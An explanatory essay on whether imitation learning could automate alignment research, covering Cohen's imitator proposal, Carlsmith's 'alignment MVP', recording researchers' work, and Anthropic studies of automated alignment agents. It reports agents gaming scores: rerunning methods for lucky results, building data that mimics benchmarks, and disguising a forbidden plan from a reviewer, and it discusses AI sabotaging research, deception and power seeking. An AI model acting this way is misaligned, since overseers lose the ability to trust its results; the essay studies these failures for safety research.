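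Even this goal needs careful wording, because a system determined to find out what the person would have done might operate on the person's brain, as Taylor and colleagues point out. They wanted a score that would rise as the imitation improved, and reduced the problem to questions and answers. The system gets a large collection of questions that one person has answered, and the researcher has to find a training method that guarantees reliably good answers to new questions.

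One candidate method was to train a second network to tell the person's answers from the system's, and to train the system to fool it. If the second network understood grammar but not content, the system would learn only to write grammatical answers. The MIRI talk adds that an imitator more capable than the second network could do things no person would do, if they were too subtle for that network to notice.

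Behaviour cloning needs no second network, because the cross-entropy loss compares the model's predictions with what the person wrote at every token. But the loss gives the words that express a decisive step in an argument no more weight than any others. Suppose a research memo of 10,000 tokens depends on an idea that takes up ten of them. A model that misses the idea might have an extra loss of 3 on each of those tokens, which raises its average loss by only 0.003.

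Taylor and colleagues also doubted that imitation would work for very hard tasks, such as designing a new type of jet engine. The system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering itself. Developers have since mostly rewarded models directly for success on technical tasks.

Cohen, who later made the safety case for imitators with Hutter, went further in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). He imagined putting a group of cooperative people in a house with a computer, showing them pictures, videos and recordings, and storing whatever they typed in response. A learner would infer the group's policy, and its developers would freeze it once they were satisfied. They could then run very many copies at much faster than human speed. Cohen wanted the copies to stop anyone from building dangerous AI rather than do research.

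A commenter objected that dangerous AI would probably arrive before safe imitators. A copy accurate enough to be safe needs expensive data about people, and it has to reproduce many details that don't matter for the task, such as how an old memory sways a decision. An AI trained to reach a goal can ignore such details. Cohen answered that an imitator has to predict people only in the situations it will meet, and that an AI trying to take over the world would also need to understand human strategy. He conceded that in a game like chess, rewarding success takes far less data than imitation. The evidence so far supports the commenter, since today's leading research agents have all gone through reinforcement learning.

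Others suggested setting such copies to work on alignment. If 1,000 copies each worked ten times as fast as the original researcher, they would do about 190 years of her work in a week. This would help with problems she could solve given enough time. If she had a 1% chance per year of work of finding a certain idea, and the copies' chances were independent, there would be about an 85% chance that at least one copy would find it that week. More copies wouldn't help if her assumptions would always keep her from considering the idea. Someone would also have to pick out the good idea from 190 years of other work.

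### Tool, collaborator or replacement

How much imitation has to supply depends on what people keep for themselves.

| Role | What people still do | What the recordings must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for set tasks | Choose the question, plan the work, check each result | Many finished examples of the task |
| Collaborator | Set the direction and share in the judgement | Drafts, criticism, failed attempts and reasons for changing course |
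| Replacement | Little or nothing | Whole projects, including how the researcher learned what she didn't know at the start |

A tool might write the code for an experiment that someone has already designed, or turn rough notes into a draft. Pre-training data contain enormous numbers of finished programs and articles, so imitation already supplies much of this ability. The tool can save time even if it sometimes fails. If a task takes an hour by hand, checking takes ten minutes and the tool succeeds 80% of the time, a researcher using it spends an average of 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes per task.

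A collaborator has to do things nobody asked for, such as noticing that an experiment lacks a control group or arguing that the team should drop a line of work. Experienced colleagues do this mostly in conversation, which leaves little written record for a model to learn from. A collaborator must also respond to the project's latest results, which can't be in the model's training data.

An agent that replaces a human researcher has to choose its own questions, decide when an answer is good enough and carry what it learns from one project to the next. If Byrnes is right about networks with fixed weights, an imitation-trained agent could not do this in a field whose concepts were new to it. Developers would also need a reason to trust its results without checking each step. Cohen and Hutter's argument that a good imitator does roughly what a person would do is one such reason, though it concerns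 extinction, not the quality of research.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates a system's ability from its independence. He uses the alignment researcher Jan Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, though people might still supervise it. "Hand-off" is his term for the point at which people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the work. An imitation-trained agent as able as the best researcher could therefore remain a collaborator for as long as its developers wanted.

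Carlsmith considers the MVP a better target than building a safe superintelligence with human labour alone. A safe superintelligence would itself count as an MVP, so people who could build one could also build an MVP. But they might be able to build an MVP even if they couldn't build a safe superintelligence by themselves.

### Recording the steps behind a paper

Papers are a poor record of the research process. Suppose a researcher tries ten ideas and publishes the one that works. A model trained on her papers can learn what a successful idea looks like when written up, but the papers don't show her realising after two days that an idea is failing. Laskin and colleagues' transformer had a similar gap in its training data when it learned only from expert play, and it mostly failed to explore.

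In 2023 an engineer at Google proposed that alignment researchers record their work so that future models could imitate it. The most convenient source of such records was the version history of shared documents. Given a half-finished document, a model could predict the author's next insertion or deletion, instead of writing a polished text from beginning to end. It would also learn from reviewers' comments how the author dealt with criticism.

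Researchers could also record their screens, keystrokes and meetings, or talk through their reasoning as they worked. The researcher Neel Nanda had already filmed himself solving a small research problem, and he estimated that narrating his thoughts would make his normal work take 10–20% longer.

The engineer expected models trained this way to level off at or below human ability but to compensate by working faster and in greater numbers. The models also seemed less likely to deceive people or exploit a flawed reward than systems trained on human feedback. Even if developers eventually needed rewards, imitation could bring a model most of the way to the ability they wanted. No other field appeared to be collecting such data, so alignment research might gain an advantage over work that makes AI more powerful. The drawbacks were that dangerous or private information could leak and that people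 might think joining the field meant accepting constant surveillance.

The proposal doesn't seem to have produced a public collection of such recordings. A dataset of alignment papers and forum posts already existed, but it contained finished writing. Two years later, Carlsmith still considered scarce data one of the serious obstacles, because the field is young and has few experts who could provide examples or feedback.

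Wide participation might not have been enough either. If 100 researchers each recorded 1,500 hours a year, they would produce 150,000 hours, about twice as much as the video OpenAI used for Minecraft. But if each finished two projects a year, the recordings would cover only 200 complete projects, far fewer than the number of simple key-and-door tasks that Laskin and colleagues' transformer learned best from.

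Recordings also leave out whatever the researcher didn't type or say. If she abandons an experiment because it reminds her of one that failed years ago, the recording shows only that she closed the file. A model trained on the recording has to guess why.

### Work that can be checked and work that can't

People need to know whether an automated researcher's work is good before they rely on it. Carlsmith distinguishes judging the output from judging the process that produced it. For example, a reader deciding whether to believe a textbook on string theory can check its equations or find out who wrote it and how, and most people do some of both.

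Judging an AI system's output can be difficult even for someone more capable than the system. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels. It might easily copy a plot from an obscure book, but a cleverer human reader would have to search a whole library to detect the copying. An automated researcher could similarly present someone else's idea as new.

Some kinds of research output are easier to judge than others. Some work aims to improve a single number, such as the loss when predicting text, and anybody can see whether it improved. Most experimental work on alignment is more like ordinary science. Researchers disagree about what a result means, but they can test the predictions of each interpretation with further experiments. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work in fields like physics and biology, and he is fairly optimistic about automating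 experimental alignment research.

He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include working out how a future system might become dangerous and deciding whether an overall plan is safe. Philosophers and forecasters face the same difficulty, and their disagreements can last for generations. Einstein's relativity was a deep change in concepts, but it doesn't count as conceptual in this sense because astronomers could test its predictions.

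When researchers can't fully check a human colleague's work, they rely on what they know about the person, and they usually have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do honest work. An AI might instead tell its readers what they already believe, exploit a flaw in the test, or produce something that nobody knows how to assess. It might even sabotage the research, in which case only results that others can check thoroughly would be safe to use.

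Carlsmith mentions imitation as one way to restore this kind of trust. Suppose Bob is a first-rate alignment researcher, and a developer trains an AI on enough of his work that it reliably performs at his level. Carlsmith says this would be a fast path to an alignment MVP if the developer could trust the AI to act like Bob even where nobody can check its output. He leaves open whether the method would work, since little data on Bob exists and nobody can train on his thoughts directly, but he thinks experiments could help answer the question.

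In experimental research, a copy of Bob would bring his skill in choosing experiments, but trust in him matters less because other people can repeat the experiments. A faithful copy would be worth much more in conceptual research, where Bob's good record might be the best evidence available that his conclusions are right.

Faithfulness is also hardest to establish in conceptual work. Experts could read memos by Bob and by the copy on the same questions and guess who wrote each one. If they guessed right 50 times out of 100, their true rate could still be between about 40% and 60%, and the result would hold only for questions like those. The copy might also convince Bob's colleagues by its style alone, as early imitations of ChatGPT did with crowd workers. It would make sense to ask Bob whether he would defend each argument.

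An agent that perfectly imitated an alignment researcher would also reproduce that researcher's mistakes. Alignment researchers disagree about whose work is good, so a developer who chooses one to imitate is taking a side. Imitating several researchers with opposing views and having the copies criticise each other would expose these disagreements without settling them.

Imitation might be more useful for reviewing research than for writing it. Carlsmith describes training an AI to reproduce the verdicts of a slow and expensive evaluation, perhaps one in which several experts each examine part of a proposal, and then using that AI within a new evaluation. Such an AI is a model of the judge, with the same strengths and weaknesses as the formulas fitted to clinicians' ratings, and it would be much cheaper than asking the experts each time. If developers then rewarded an automated researcher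 for getting favorable verdicts, the researcher could learn to exploit the reviewer's mistakes, as DeepSeek feared would happen with its networks that predicted people's preferences.

Carlsmith would automate experimental research first. Automated researchers could run many experiments on evaluation methods, such as whether a debate between two AIs helps a person reach the right answer. They could also look inside models for signs of deception. The best methods could then help people judge conceptual work. He expects this order to work because he thinks building an alignment MVP probably doesn't require major conceptual advances.

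### Agents that had a score to improve

Two studies from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested agents on alignment problems with a clear score. The agents had been trained by reinforcement learning as well as imitation. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), they worked on an imitation problem: how to train a strong base model on a much weaker model's answers so that it outperforms the weaker model. The setup stands in for a future in which people have to train AI systems more capable than themselves.

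If the teacher scores $w$, the student scores $s$ after learning from it, and the student could reach $c$ with ideal training, the result is

$$\frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

For example, if the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student could get 80%, a result of 0.23 means the student got 64.6% right.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, or 800 hours in total. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they worked about 112 hours in total, so the agents worked roughly seven times as long.

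The best method also worked on other tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When the team applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic notes that it tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method, but it also notes that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they are given.

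The trial suggests that a thousand copies of Bob would probably need deliberate variety. When all nine agents started from the same instructions, they quickly settled on similar ideas and ended with a little under three times the human score. They did much better when each began with a different vague hint, such as to try reweighting the data.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed with *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which covered ten problems. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train an unwanted behavior out of a small open model. Other agents first surveyed the published methods. Each of the five then proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. The agents could see each other's scores and continued for up to 48 hours or until they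 stopped improving. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

For each of three to five benchmarks, the score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would get 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%. If a method brought no improvement on one benchmark, its overall score was zero, however well it did on the others.

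| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
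| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answers | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% |

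The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen using that benchmark worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they improved behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. The methods transferred better than in April, perhaps because the agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. When the agents worked on only one, the gains didn't generalise.

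### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored in the same way as the agents' methods. The ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

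The team doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted one idea and never saw its score, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 were equally good and the scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Five agents worked in parallel, so the 6.4 hours amount to about 32 hours of agent time.

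The case for the agents is stronger on price, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their scores, but all of them had read the human literature, so this doesn't show that they could do without human ideas. They relied on that literature heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach, in which the model learns to imitate those of its own answers that don't flatter the user. Without the literature survey, the sycophancy score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this was a single run.

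The agents also proposed less familiar methods when another AI rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, and the winning methods scored as well or better on the benchmarks. In the simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% was measured with the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on, so the version trained on its data and the released model may differ more on failures the audit doesn't cover.

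Agents cheated in both studies. In April, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In August, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Other agents built training data that mimicked the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. An agent trained to imitate people might also cheat, because human researchers sometimes repeat an analysis until it gives the result they want, and a faithful copy would do so about as often.

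### Questions without a score

Open-ended research was much harder for the agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. The papers' authors judged the results.

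The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the successful agents in Chen and colleagues' study, so a weaker model can't explain the difference. The more likely cause is the task, which had no score the agents could use to see which of their ideas were working.

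Two papers are a very small sample. The judges also knew how they had answered the question themselves, which might make them undervalue a different approach. No group of people was given the same six days for comparison, so it is hard to say how much progress to expect. Still, the result fits the distinction between tools and collaborators, since these agents were already good tools but lacked the judgement that a collaborator needs.

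### How to test an assistant trained only by imitation

Reinforcement learning had shaped all the agents in these studies, so none of the studies tests an imitator, and the agents' successes don't show that imitation would be enough. The agents failed on open questions, but imitation might still work there, since nobody had trained them on recordings of researchers working on such questions.

The set-up around an agent matters too. In the two Anthropic studies, a scoring program tested every idea and the agents built on the best ones. A purely imitative agent in the same position could propose methods as a human researcher would, and the scores would determine which ones it built on. It might do well, but the agent and scoring program together would no longer be purely imitative.

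A better test would train three versions of one base model. The first would imitate only published papers and code. The second would also imitate recordings of researchers at work, including their failed projects, because selecting only successful projects would introduce a measure of success into the training. The third would be trained like the second, then with reinforcement learning on scored research tasks. The base model's training data would need to contain as little text as possible from models trained with reinforcement learning.

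All three would then work with the same tools and budget on two sets of problems. The first would be problems with scores, like the ten alignment failures. The second would be questions from unpublished papers, which human researchers would also work on for the same amount of time, as a comparison. The judges shouldn't know who did the work, and they should include experts who didn't write the original papers.

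If the second version did better than the first on the open questions, the recordings would have supplied something that papers lack. If the third version did best only on the scored problems, reinforcement learning would have helped mainly where success is easy to measure. The experimenters could also compare how often each version cheated with how often the recorded researchers did.

Such a test would need far more than two papers. Even with 20 questions for each version, acceptance rates of 50% and 20% would be weak evidence of a difference, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in ten. The recordings would probably be the most expensive part, and they would have to exist before training began.
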